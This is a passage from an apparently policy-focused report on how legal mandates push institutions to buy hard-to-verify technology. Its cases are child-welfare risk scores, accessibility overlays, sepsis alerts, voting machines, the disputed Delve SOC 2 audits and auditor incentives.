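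Grimon and Mills measured whether children were hurt less often, which none of the Allegheny studies did. Their randomised trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Screening teams could see the score for one randomly chosen group of families. For the rest, the software hid the score and the teams worked as before. A family stayed in the same group if it was reported again, which mattered because the average child appeared in about two reports. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

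The researchers then looked at statewide hospital records for the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. Children in the comparison group had an average of 0.21 injury-related hospital visits each. The average was 0.06 lower, or 29%, for children whose teams could see the score, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The share of children with the worst hospital records was also lower in this group, at about 0.5% compared with 1.6%.

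Hospital injuries are also a proxy, since they include falls from bicycles and leave out abuse that never reaches a doctor. Visits that doctors recorded as maltreatment were too rare to show a clear change. But injuries are a much closer measure of the harm a child-protection agency exists to prevent than the agency's own removal decisions are. Grimon and Mills also checked whether parents had become more wary of hospitals. Visits for cancer and COVID-19 didn't fall, which suggests that parents had not.

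Teams with the score investigated no more families than teams without it, but they chose better which families to investigate, though not by following the score. Their notes show that they paid more attention to the new allegation and to which adult had custody, perhaps because the score had already summed up the family's history. The trial therefore supports giving a score to a team of experienced people who can ignore it, but not replacing the team with the score.

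The study has weaknesses. The researchers had not planned to restrict the hospital results to the first year, although they report that the main findings hold for the full sample. They also found that access to the score halved the gaps in harm between racial groups, but only about 4% of the children were recorded as Black, roughly 140 in the hospital sample. That is too few to provide much evidence in the argument over Allegheny.

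The model cost $250,000 to develop and $15,000 a year to maintain. At those prices, one of ACF's $600,000 grants would pay for a similar model for three years and leave about half the money for training and evaluation.

### How the display changes decisions

A score that works in a trial may have less influence once it becomes routine. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. For technical reasons, screening teams could see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon, so the researchers compared decisions made with and without it. Teams that could see the score investigated fewer low-risk families and sent more of them to an informal assessment. Decisions about high-risk families didn't change. The effects were small and faded over time, even as staff appeared to consult the score more often.

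Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge a serious flaw in the comparison. Because timestamps were unreliable, they couldn't separate pre-launch morning and afternoon sessions to check whether the two already differed. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams screened in 37%, although the average risk score was the same.

The researchers also made a comparison that doesn't depend on the time of day. The team's screen showed each score with a colour, from green to red, and they compared children just above and just below each colour boundary, whose underlying risks were almost identical. Crossing from orange to red made both screening-in and formal investigation more likely. If that result is right, some families faced an investigation because of where a designer set the boundary. Most of the other boundaries made no difference. Crossing from "very low" to "low"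 risk made screening-in less likely, which makes little sense and may be chance.

If a county installs a well-tested model with a new display, the display could change who gets investigated even though the model's calculations stay the same. Few buyers would think to ask a vendor about the display's colours.

### Why one county's result doesn't verify the tool in another

Eckerd offered Illinois its track record in Florida, but even if accurate, that record was little guide to how the model would perform in Illinois. A model's performance depends on the records it uses, and Illinois had erased some of the most useful ones. It also depends on the families being scored. More than half of Allegheny's reports involve a Black child, so the Colorado trial can't show how its model would perform for a population like that.

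Staff discretion matters just as much. The Colorado teams could disregard any score, while in Allegheny the highest scores make investigation the default. The Colorado county also screened in only about 30% of reports for investigation, well below the national average. A county that already investigates most reports would have less room to improve its choices.

Results vary. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a 2022 study by Parker and colleagues in which predictive models led to more investigation of poorer families in some counties of a state and to smaller disparities in others. They also cite Eiermann's 2024 study of 121 counties, which found no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments. Both studies concerned models that staff used after screening, so they don't contradict the Colorado trial, but they are a reason not to assume that its benefits extend to other stages.

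Some of the evidence on those later stages is encouraging. The economist Jason Baron told StateScoop that a model for managing cases led to fewer repeat reports in a randomised trial in Northampton, Pennsylvania. ACF's brief also suggests using predictive models to assign staff and match children with foster carers, but neither randomised trial tested those uses.

An agency can do part of the checking cheaply by running the model on reports from three years ago, without showing anyone the scores, and comparing the scores with what hospitals later recorded. That would expose missing data and inflated percentages. To learn whether the model improves decisions, the agency needs a trial like Colorado's, and most agencies would need help to run one. Detecting an effect half as large with the same confidence would take about four times as many children, or nearly 14,000. Few counties could recruit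 that many in a year. Several of ACF's grant winners could do it together if they used their models for the same purpose and counted the same injuries.

### Who built the tools, who tested them and who paid

Outside funders covered part of the cost of testing Allegheny County's tool. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) lists the Richard King Mellon Foundation, Casey Family Programs and a pool of local foundations among the supporters of the tool's development and evaluation. A research centre at Princeton University funded the Colorado trial.

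| Tool | Who built it | Who evaluated it | Who paid for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois | Eckerd Connects and Mindshare | No known independent evaluation in Illinois | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | University researchers working with the county | A Stanford team hired by competition; later, two of the developers and an outside economist | The county and foundations, for the Stanford work |
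| Colorado model | Vaithianathan's research centre | Two outside economists, with the developers' help | A Princeton research centre |

Eckerd is a nonprofit, so nonprofit status doesn't explain the difference. Illinois had $366,000 for a product, more than the Colorado model cost to develop, but it gave caseworkers the scores without a public test. Allegheny chose its evaluators before it had any results to defend. Outside funding also removed much of the reason an agency on a tight budget has to skip the test.

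The favourable evidence still comes from a small group of researchers. Vaithianathan helped build both of the tested tools and co-wrote two of the studies, and the Colorado trial belonged to a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Her centre also supplied the scores and the random assignments. Grimon and Mills guarded against bias by registering the trial in advance and taking their main results from hospital records that the developers didn't control. And Vaithianathan co-wrote a study that found small and fading effects, which would do little to help sell the tools. ACF requires its ten grant winners to evaluate their pilots, and the results will be most useful where the evaluators had no part in building the model.

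## Does the pattern appear with websites, hospital alerts and voting machines?

The pattern only partly fits these cases. A federal rule gives American towns a deadline to make their websites usable by disabled people, and companies sell cheap software that promises to do this automatically. The evidence that the software works is poor, but there is also little evidence that the rule caused governments to buy it. In hospitals and polling places, the law explains less about which product institutions chose than about why they acted.

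### What the website rule requires

The US Justice Department issued the rule in April 2024 under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). It requires state and local governments' websites and mobile apps to meet level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1, an international technical standard. For example, according to the department's guide for small governments, *Accessibility of Web Content and Mobile Apps*, videos need captions, and images need text descriptions that a screen reader, a program that turns a page into speech, can read aloud to blind residents.

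The rule doesn't require a particular product, so it is an outcome duty. But the outcome is much more precise than "a safe school". For example, the standard requires some text to contrast with its background by a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1, which anyone can measure. A town that reaches only 4.45 to 1 still complies if it can prove that the difference doesn't make the page harder to use. The rule also exempts some material, such as archived pages and old documents that nobody needs for a current service.

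A town has to make sure its calendar, maps and payment system meet the standard even if an outside company supplies them. Residents can sue a town that falls short, and a court can make it pay their legal fees. A blind resident who tries to pay a water bill finds out within minutes whether the page works, whereas a school inspector may only count the scanners at the door.

Many governments were badly prepared. ABC 17 News reported on a survey of more than 1,000 local officials in which most did not understand what the rule would require them to fix. Route Fifty's *Government websites are littered with accessibility issues, research finds* (2025) describes a scan of almost 35,000 pages on nearly 800 government sites that found an average of 307 violations per page. CivicPlus, which ran the survey with a nonprofit, and AudioEye, which did the scan, both sell accessibility services and benefit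 if the problem looks large. But the pages are public, so anyone can check AudioEye's count.

### How an overlay works

An overlay is software that a website's owner adds to existing pages to make them more accessible. The town usually pastes a short piece of code into its site. When a resident opens a page, the browser loads the vendor's script, which changes the resident's copy of the page. The script may add buttons for larger text and stronger colours, supply missing image descriptions, or try to make the page work without a mouse.

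The script doesn't change the files on the town's server, so the original faults come back if it fails to load or the town stops paying for it.

Some of an overlay's features are redundant because browsers and screen readers can already enlarge text or read it aloud, according to the University of Iowa's advice on overlays. The more important faults in a website are harder to repair automatically. The university says overlays can't reliably write image descriptions, link text or form labels. Suppose a town posts a map of closed bus stops as an image. Software might describe it as a street map with red dots, which is accurate but doesn't tell anyone whether the stop outside the library is open. Better AI will write better descriptions, but it will still have to infer why the town posted the map.

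Overlays can also conflict with screen readers, hide barriers that remain and create a false sense of compliance, according to studies cited in *From Struggle to Success* (2026). That paper presents a rival kind of assistant for screen-reader users, so it is not an entirely disinterested source. But Illinois DoIT, the state's technology department, has nothing to sell and reached a similar view. Its *Accessibility Overlays* says that overlays sometimes make accessibility worse and advises against putting them on state websites for now, though it accepts that they may eventually become effective.

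### The case against accessiBe

The best-documented overlay is accessiBe's accessWidget. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the Federal Trade Commission's complaint quotes an advertisement that promised businesses compliance "in 48 hours for only $490 per year." The FTC alleged that in a number of instances the product had failed to make basic parts of a page accessible, including menus, headings, tables and images.

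The Federal Trade Commission also alleged that accessiBe formatted articles and reviews on other websites to look like independent opinions. If so, a buyer who searched for outside evidence could have found the company's own marketing.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order*, issued on April 21, 2025, requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It cannot claim that its automated products make any website meet WCAG, or keep a site compliant as its content changes, unless it has reliable evidence. The evidence must come from tests or studies that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

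The company must also tell customers, before they owe any money, that its product won't fix barriers on other web domains unless those domains use it too. This would matter to a town that has the overlay on its home page but has residents pay their bills on another company's domain, because the federal rule also covers the payment page.

Like the Evolv settlement, the order deals with the evidence behind advertising and doesn't show how well the product works on a typical website. AccessWidget may make some pages easier for some people to use. Testers could check by asking screen-reader users to do tasks, such as renewing a library card, on the same sites with the overlay on and off. Each site would be its own comparison, so the test would cost far less than a trial of weapons scanners or child-welfare scores.

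An overlay doesn't reliably protect its buyer from lawsuits either. Fredrikson says plaintiffs have sued scores of companies that used accessiBe, alleging that their websites were inaccessible. That figure doesn't show that overlays attract lawsuits, because it leaves out how many customers weren't sued and how often similar companies without overlays were sued.

At least one disappointed buyer has sued. *Accessibility Tool Procurement* (Accessibility.com, 2026) describes a small dermatology practice in New York that bought an overlay for $490 in August 2022, renewed it a year later and filed a class action in June 2024, saying it had relied on the vendor's promises about accessibility and the ADA. The allegations remain unproven. The 2024 rule doesn't apply to the practice because it is a private business, and it bought the overlay before the rule existed. If its account is right, concern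 about the ADA was driving overlay sales well before governments had a deadline.

### Did the rule lead governments to buy overlays?

Governments had a reason to buy these products, and people they trust were pointing them to some. In April 2026, the National Association of Counties' *Digital Accessibility & ADA Compliance Guide* listed UserWay and AudioEye as tools, and described UserWay as automatically finding and fixing code errors. A county official with no technical staff could easily read that list as an endorsement.

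The same guide also tells counties to check vendors' claims before buying, ask for a demonstration or trial access, and test important services with disabled people. Officials who followed this advice would not be making an unverified purchase. But checking claims takes skill, and one document the guide tells counties to request is a template in which the vendor describes the accessibility of its own product. Zick and colleagues' warning about checklists therefore applies here too.

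The guide also says that "visible, documented steps" may count in a county's favour if someone challenges its content. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument, since a county could gain some protection by showing effort whether or not its pages improve. But most of the steps the guide suggests are useful in themselves, such as deleting outdated pages, training the people who write new ones and inviting disability groups to review key services. An overlay would be more visible than any of these and would take less work.

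Vendors' contracts can leave the buyer with the risk. CivicPlus resells AudioEye's service, and under the terms in its *AudioEye Off-Platform Solution*, customers rely on the service at their own risk. The National Association of Counties recommends a contract clause requiring the vendor to pay to defend its content in court. A large county might get such a clause, but a town of 2,000 people has little chance of changing a national company's standard terms.

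None of this shows how many governments bought overlays, or why. Mitsue-Links' *Viewing the 2025 Web Almanac* (2026) reports that the share of web pages with overlays is rising steadily, but that figure covers the whole web. The one county decision with some detail appears not to fit the pattern. In November 2025, after reviewing five vendors, staff in Black Hawk County, Iowa, cited the federal deadline when they recommended a contract for a manual audit of the county's websites, tests by people who use assistive technology, and staff training. The county board put off its approval until it had reviewed the contract. This account comes from an AI-written meeting summary, Citizen Portal's *County staff recommend accessibility contract to meet DOJ deadline* (2025), so the details need checking against the recording. If it is accurate, the rule pushed this county towards paying for evaluation.

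A government that bought an overlay to meet the deadline would belong in grade four, where the law requires an outcome and the product is the cheapest visible response. Researchers could find out how common such purchases are by looking for overlay code in government web pages. Archived copies of those pages would show roughly when each overlay appeared.

Governments serving 50,000 people or more originally had to comply with the rule by April 2026, and smaller ones a year later. If overlays spread faster in towns of 52,000 than in towns of 48,000 as the first deadline approached, the rule was probably responsible.

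### Why the deadlines moved

On April 20, 2026, four days before the first deadline, the department extended each deadline by a year. Larger governments now have until April 26, 2027, while smaller ones and special districts, such as water boards, have until April 26, 2028. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) made a similar change in May for organisations that receive its funds.

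The Justice Department said it had overestimated both the staff and the technology that governments would have. When it set the deadlines in 2024, one of its reasons was that more technology was available to make websites accessible than in 2010. In *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the department concluded that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale." It changed its mind because of letters it had received and its own observations. The department had set a national deadline partly on a belief about what tools could do, and had to move the deadline when it no longer held that belief. That is very close to the mistake Raji and colleagues warned policymakers about, although the department never told anyone to buy an overlay.

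Small governments' lack of expertise also influenced the decision. A federal office that represents small entities told officials that many small governments had no staff with the necessary technical skills. An education association feared that the deadlines would push school districts into "rapid, procedural box-checking". The department also worried about lawsuits, and that explanatory web pages linked to the standard could change without notice, leaving governments unsure what they had to do to comply.

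Disability organisations opposed any delay. The National Federation of the Blind pointed out that the rule had been under discussion for 14 years and already excused governments from changes that would be an undue burden. The department replied that a town would still have to spend time and money proving it qualified, possibly in court. That is a fair answer for a town that would use the extra year to fix its website, but less convincing for one that has no web staff now and will have none next April.

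The department estimates that the delay will save governments about $2.8 billion over ten years, in present value. About $1 billion of this comes from paying the start-up costs later. The other $1.7 billion or so comes from having one less year of maintenance in the ten-year period, which also means one less year of accessible websites. The department said it couldn't put a figure on what disabled residents lose in that year, so its estimate doesn't show that the delay is worth it.

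The extension may also make overlays more attractive. The department said it might propose changes to the rule, and the National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) reported in June that the department planned to look for ways to lower the cost of compliance. A town unsure what the rule will require in 2028 has a good reason to put off rebuilding its website, and a cheap yearly overlay subscription lets it show some effort while it waits. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, warned in November that the extension had looked like a respite but now left a tight timeline.

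### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly, so hospitals want to recognise it early. They also have to report how they treat it. A hospital that notices sepsis sooner may look better in those reports, which gives it some reason to buy software that predicts which patients will develop it.

However, the reporting duty doesn't require hospitals to predict sepsis. Nurses can watch for it by checking each patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure against a list of warning signs. Hospitals would also want to prevent sepsis deaths without the reporting duty. The link between the rule and the purchases is therefore weak, and most purchases probably belong in grade five.

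Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that uses those records to calculate a patient's risk of sepsis. In 2021, outside researchers published a test of the model on patients at a hospital that had not helped to build it. The model performed much worse than Epic had reported. Hospitals were already using it by then, so they had adopted an unverified tool.

A sepsis model can look better on old records than it is at the bedside. If it raises a patient's score when a doctor orders antibiotics, it will seem to predict many cases correctly, but in those cases the doctor already suspected an infection and the alert adds nothing. To learn whether a model helps, a hospital should count only the alerts that arrive before treatment begins. It can do this by running the model for a few months with the scores hidden from staff and comparing the scores with later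 diagnoses.

A sepsis model needs such a check at each hospital, just as a child-welfare model needs one in each county. A growing share of hospitals say they evaluate most of their predictive models for accuracy.

### Voting machines

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 shows that a law can push institutions to buy technology they can't easily judge, even when the technology isn't AI. Congress passed it after the disputed 2000 presidential election, when Florida officials struggled to interpret punch-card ballots. The Act offered states money to replace punch-card and lever machines and set deadlines for new equipment.

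Some of the new machines recorded votes directly in electronic memory, without a paper ballot that the voter could check. Others scanned paper ballots. A county could use either kind, so the Act does much more to explain why a county replaced its old machines than why it chose paperless ones. The link between the Act and the purchase of new equipment is close to grade two, because federal money paid for a particular kind of replacement, though many products qualified. Its link to the choice of a paperless machine is no tighter than grade four.

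Paperless machines are also unusually hard for a buyer to test. Election staff can cast 100 practice votes and confirm that the machine counts 100, but this won't reveal whether somebody could tamper with the software on election day. To find that out, security experts need access to the machine and preferably its code, which the vendor controls. A county with paper ballots depends much less on such a test because it can count a sample by hand after each election and compare the result with the machine's.

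### Finding out and backing out

A town with a website can find out whether its purchase works sooner than the other two kinds of buyer can. A clerk can install NVDA, a free screen reader that the county association lists beside the commercial tools, and try to apply for a dog licence without looking at the screen. A blind resident would be a better tester and could do it the same afternoon. A town that never checks its overlay therefore can't easily blame the high cost of testing, which explains much about schools and scanners. Staff who don't understand the rule may not know they should check.

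An overlay is also the easiest of the three products to give up. The town deletes a few lines of code and loses, at accessiBe's advertised price, at most a $490 subscription. It still has to repair the website, with less time than it had when it bought the overlay. A hospital can switch off a sepsis alert almost as quickly, but it needs to be sure that nurses who relied on the alert go back to looking for signs of sepsis themselves. A county that wants to give up its paperless voting machines has to replace them at every polling place and retrain its poll workers before the next election, and the federal grant that paid for the first set may already be spent.

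## What happens when the proof of compliance is itself for sale?

A buyer who can't test a product can ask for proof that somebody else has. But the proof is also a product, and judging the auditor who supplied it can be as hard as judging the software. The difficulty is greatest when the audited company chooses and pays its own auditor and the customer who asked for the certificate only wants to file it, because none of the three then has an immediate reason to want a thorough audit. The same would be true of an audit of a frontier AI developer.

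A 2026 dispute over Delve, an American start-up that sells AI software for passing security audits, shows how a market for proof of compliance could go wrong, though nobody has yet established whether it did in this case.

### What a SOC 2 report is

A SOC 2 report, which only a certified public accountant can issue, describes how a company protects the data it handles for customers. The accountant examines whether the company's safeguards, called controls, are suitably designed and working, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. A control might be a rule that employees lose access to customer files the day they leave.

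The company writes the part of the report that describes its systems and lists its controls. The auditor decides how to test each control, records the results and gives an overall opinion. In a Type II report, the auditor tests how well the controls worked over a period, often several months.

No general law requires a SOC 2 report, but large companies often demand one before signing a contract. Public agencies also accept these reports from AI vendors, including some whose FactSheets contain no performance results. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), security expert Jeff Brown says the report was "never meant to be a security guarantee". It is evidence that certain controls worked during a limited period.

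### What Delve sold

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to found Delve, which soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The company promised that AI agents would collect evidence, write reports and watch for gaps, so customers could finish compliance work in days rather than months. It also offered help with HIPAA, the mandatory federal law on health records.

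In March 2026 an anonymous critic accused the company Delve of faking compliance (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The author claims to work for a former customer and to have compared notes with several others. The author says the product contained hardly any AI. Customers' staff mostly took screenshots by hand and accepted forms that Delve had already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The author also says a public web page listing the customer's security measures was ready before the customer had done any work.

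DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when it learned that the customer was considering a competitor. The lower price would also include a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the test, that would have been $30 an hour. The customer says it received an automated scan instead.

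DeepDelver presents the customer as partly at fault. The customer adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken a week. When Delve's AI told a prospective client that the penetration test had happened, the customer's staff "kept [their] mouths shut".

### The leaked reports

The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions. It rests on a spreadsheet, accessible to anyone with the link, that led to hundreds of audit reports. Customers learned of it from an anonymous email in December 2025. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them.

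That figure is weaker evidence that the reports were nearly identical than news coverage often suggests, because some overlap is normal. Hundreds of honest leases can share a clause about repairs. Delve makes a similar point in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that customers adopt a standard set of controls and that auditors supply the templates.

The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that the auditor couldn't test how the company handled security incidents because none had occurred, and all left out the same word in that sentence. All 259 also reported no significant changes to key staff and no departing customers.

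If each company independently had a 95% chance of going three months without a significant change to key staff, the probability that all 259 did so would be about one in 590,000. Even at 99%, it would be only about 7%. So it is very unlikely that auditors checked all these companies and found no such change at any of them.

But the files may not be the final reports customers received. Kaushik told customers in an email that the links led to drafts. Delve says that the customer gets a draft report to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. Placeholder text in a draft would be careless but harmless if the auditors later replaced it with real results.

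DeepDelver argues that auditors signed reports without reading them. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its business, and each draft carried an audit firm's licence number, so the firm could sign without changing anything. Signing unread would therefore have been easy. To find out whether it happened, an investigator would need to compare the drafts with the signed reports and ask the auditors for their notes on each test. Even 20 customers could settle much of the question by sharing their signed reports.

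### The company's reply and the inquiries

Delve denies the allegations. In its first reply, the company said that independent, accredited auditors issue every final report, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that its prefilled documents are only starting points. It also said it had more than 120 automated integrations, not the 14 its critic had counted.

The second reply was more apologetic. Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, halting any automation involved in the auditors' work, and offering customers free repeat audits. This was not an admission of fraud, but it is difficult to see why the company would drop firms it had just described as independent and accredited unless it had found something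 wrong with them.

Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, taken internal data and used it in a smear campaign. That may be true, and it would be a good reason to distrust the critic's motives, but it has little bearing on whether the reports are genuine. Delve had already told customers that the spreadsheet was its own.

A measure of speed can easily pass for a measure of quality. He also noted, for example, that even the critic admitted Delve's AI had automated 70% of a security questionnaire. The critic complained that many of those answers were false because the AI had drawn them from inaccurate policies. The 70% is the share of questions the software answered, and nobody has published the share it answered correctly.

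Delve soon disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", The Tech reported. A lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI, also names Delve as a defendant because it had reportedly certified another company in the case. Neither the investor's decision to distance itself nor the complaint in the lawsuit is evidence of what happened in the audits.

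The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has said it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC services. It doesn't name the vendor, but the description fits Delve. As of June 2026, its notice included no findings. The AICPA promised to act against members who had not followed professional standards and to refer unlicensed firms to state regulators.

Those powers apply to accountants, and Delve isn't an accounting firm. If an inquiry found that auditors had signed whatever the software produced, they could lose their licences, but the profession couldn't discipline the software company. The Federal Trade Commission could still act against false advertising, as it did over accessiBe's claims about its website overlay.

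### Why a thorough auditor may lose business

Accountants had described the danger before the Delve story broke. The Journal of Accountancy reported in February 2026 that dozens of companies sell SOC software, and that some promise a report within weeks or even hours. Most of these companies can't sign a report themselves, so they refer customers to a network of accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said some template reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

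O'Brien's firm benefits if buyers distrust its cheaper competitors. The software companies answer that they make audits more accessible, and their critics partly agree. A program that reads security settings directly from a customer's systems can give an auditor better evidence than dozens of screenshots. The problem arises when the software company also controls which auditor gets the work.

The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists ways that proof of compliance can be for sale. A software company may sell the audit as part of a package and set the auditor's fee, fix the completion date, or insist on sitting in when the auditor talks to the client. Some contracts forbid the software company and the audit firm from disparaging each other, which could stop an auditor from telling a client that the software had missed something. Others charge the auditor for access to the evidence.

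Referrals may matter more than any of these terms. Suppose each client is worth $10,000 to an auditor in future profit. An auditor that fails one client it found itself risks $10,000. If a software company sent it 100 clients and might stop after a single failure, one honest report would put $1 million at risk, even if the auditor remained formally independent.

Delve's sales staff said that none of its customers had ever failed an audit, according to DeepDelver. That doesn't necessarily mean the audits were lax, since companies can fix their faults before the auditor arrives. But if no company can fail, buyers learn nothing from knowing that a company passed. Suppose 30% of companies have a serious security gap. If every company passes, 30% of certified companies have a gap. If auditors instead fail four in five of the companies with gaps and pass all the others, the share among certified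 companies falls to about 8%.

Some customers don't seem to want that information. DeepDelver says quite a few large companies ticked a box without ever opening the report. Others asked to see the risk assessment and the penetration test behind it, and the author's company lost several deals because it couldn't answer honestly. These customers did more to punish a bad report than any auditor had. If most customers were this strict, a worthless report would be hard to sell.

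### What a reader of one report can't see

A single template report can look perfectly good. The copying becomes visible only when someone compares two reports, which is difficult because SOC 2 reports are restricted to readers who know the company and its services. A customer normally sees only its own supplier's report. People outside Delve and its auditors could compare 494 reports only after a leak.

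The accountants' inspection system had a similar weakness. Firms undergo peer review, in which another accountant examines a sample of their work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA told reviewers in May 2026 that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short deadlines, they should probably select about five files, compare them with each other and with earlier years, and look for identical tests and sample sizes, because work that isn't tailored to the client fails to meet professional standards.

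Reviewing several of a firm's reports instead of one is cheap and should help a good deal. Suppose two-fifths of the reports are copies of one template. A reviewer who opens only one report can't detect the copying, but a reviewer who picks five at random has about a two-in-three chance of drawing at least two copies. If the firm used the template for every client, a reviewer who read the five reports properly would always catch it.

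However, accounting firms generally choose and pay their own peer reviewers, so the reviewer has some of the same reasons to be lenient as the auditor. The AICPA partly compensates for this by having experts re-examine some reviewers' work. Its instructions also still leave the choice of auditor to the company under audit, or to the software firm acting for it.

### Credit ratings and guaranteed demand

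When a contract or law requires a certificate, the companies that sell it gain customers who have to buy. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, have had such customers for most of a century. In the 1930s American regulators began restricting banks from holding poorly graded bonds. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission used the grades of agencies it recognised to help decide how much capital stockbrokers needed. During the 1970s the agencies moved from charging investors for ratings to charging borrowers.

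Critics argue that these rules gave the agencies less reason to be accurate. A rating normally has value because investors believe it. Once regulation depends on ratings, a good one also works as a permit that lets banks and other regulated investors buy the bond. Suppose a company borrows $100 million and the permit attracts enough of these buyers to cut its interest rate by half a percentage point. The rating then saves the company $500,000 a year even if no investor thinks it contains any information, so an agency could lose its reputation and still keep much of its income.

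Defenders of the agencies reply that reputation still disciplines them. Investors used ratings for decades before any regulator did, and if an agency misled them, its ratings would no longer lower borrowers' interest rates. The guaranteed demand that critics blame also can't explain by itself why, in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, ratings of ordinary company bonds held up far better than ratings of securities built from home loans, since the same rules covered both.

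The way rating agencies are paid explains more of their leniency. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so an agency can annoy one of them without losing much business. But a few banks put together most of the mortgage securities. They brought the agencies one lucrative deal after another and could take the next one to a competitor. The securities were also new and complicated, so some of the rating errors may have been honest. On this view, a legal requirement mainly protects a careless certifier from losing customers, while the way the certifier is paid determines whether it has a reason to be lenient.

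In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. Borrowers still pay for ratings, which suggests many investors want them for their own purposes. But private contracts and investment policies also require ratings, so borrowers may still be buying them to meet a requirement even where the law no longer imposes one.

### Which arrangements give an auditor a reason to be honest?

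In a hypothetical audit, doing the work properly costs the auditor $4,000 more than signing a template. An honest auditor also has a one-in-five chance of losing a client worth $10,000 in future profit, an expected loss of $2,000. Signing without looking therefore saves $6,000. If someone repeats one audit in ten and catches every false report among them, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed $60,000 for honesty to pay.

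| Arrangement | What the auditor gains by signing unread | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays; nobody re-checks | $6,000 | No penalty works, because nobody would catch the auditor |
| Client chooses and pays; one audit in ten re-checked | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Outside body assigns and pays; nobody re-checks | $4,000 | No penalty works, because nobody would catch the auditor |
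| Outside body assigns and pays; one audit in ten re-checked | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Outside body assigns and pays; one audit in five re-checked | $4,000 | $20,000 |

If clients can't choose their auditor, the auditor has no reason to please them. Auditors should be assigned at random, or at least without the client's influence, and paid a fixed rate from a common fund. A client that still paid its auditor directly could delay the payment or offer the auditor other work. Where one software company sends an auditor most of its clients, these two changes would matter much more than the table suggests, because the auditor would no longer have $1 million of business depending on one result.

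Neither change gives the auditor a reason to work hard. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no client to please can still save $4,000 by signing the template, so someone has to repeat a share of the audits without warning. That person needs the same protection as the auditor, or the re-checks will have the same problem as the audits. Re-checks also have to examine the original evidence, because a second accountant who reads only the first one's report could find it clear and complete even if it is false.

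Assigning auditors from a pool has drawbacks. A company with unusual technology might get an auditor who doesn't understand it. This is a real danger with AI, so the pool would need specialists. If the fixed fee were too low, auditors would be tempted to skimp on the work, but a generous fee would burden small companies. The body running the scheme could also become slow or come under political pressure. For a low-risk product, these drawbacks may outweigh the benefit, and comparing several reports from the same auditor may be enough.

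Some of these protections don't need a national scheme. Allegheny County's early competition to evaluate its child-welfare tool, for example, gave the winning team less reason to flatter the county than an auditor seeking repeat business would have. A group of school districts could similarly choose one auditor for all the vendors that want to sell to them and charge every vendor the same fee. That auditor would have to test the actual products, which a SOC 2 audit doesn't do.

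Even a buyer with no technical staff can check whether a report is backed by evidence. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own controls at random and confirm that the evidence exists and is current. A district could ask its vendor to do the same on a video call, starting with the penetration test, because a clerk who might not understand the document would still notice if the vendor couldn't produce it.

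## When does a safety mandate produce technology that works?

A safety mandate can produce technology that works, and the catalytic converter is probably the best example. In 1970 American law set limits on car exhaust that carmakers didn't yet know how to meet, and by 1981 new cars met an amended version of those limits. The mandate succeeded largely because exhaust is measurable and the government insisted on measuring it. Few of the duties on schools and hospitals set a measurable target that the government checks.

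The strongest argument for mandates is that guaranteed sales can pay for improvements that no single buyer would fund. Suppose a company could halve its scanner's false alarms by spending $30 million on research, and schools would pay $2,000 more for the better model. If the company expects to sell 5,000 scanners, the research would bring in only $10 million. If a mandate requires 100,000 schools to buy one scanner each, the research could bring in $200 million. But the company has a reason to do the research only if inspectors reject the old model or buyers can tell the two apart. Otherwise it can sell the old model to every school and save the $30 million.

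A mandate can also help when most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Someone who pays for a cleaner car still breathes everyone else's exhaust. *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, by the historian Ann Johnson, reports that Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that consumers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market.

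### How the exhaust limits worked

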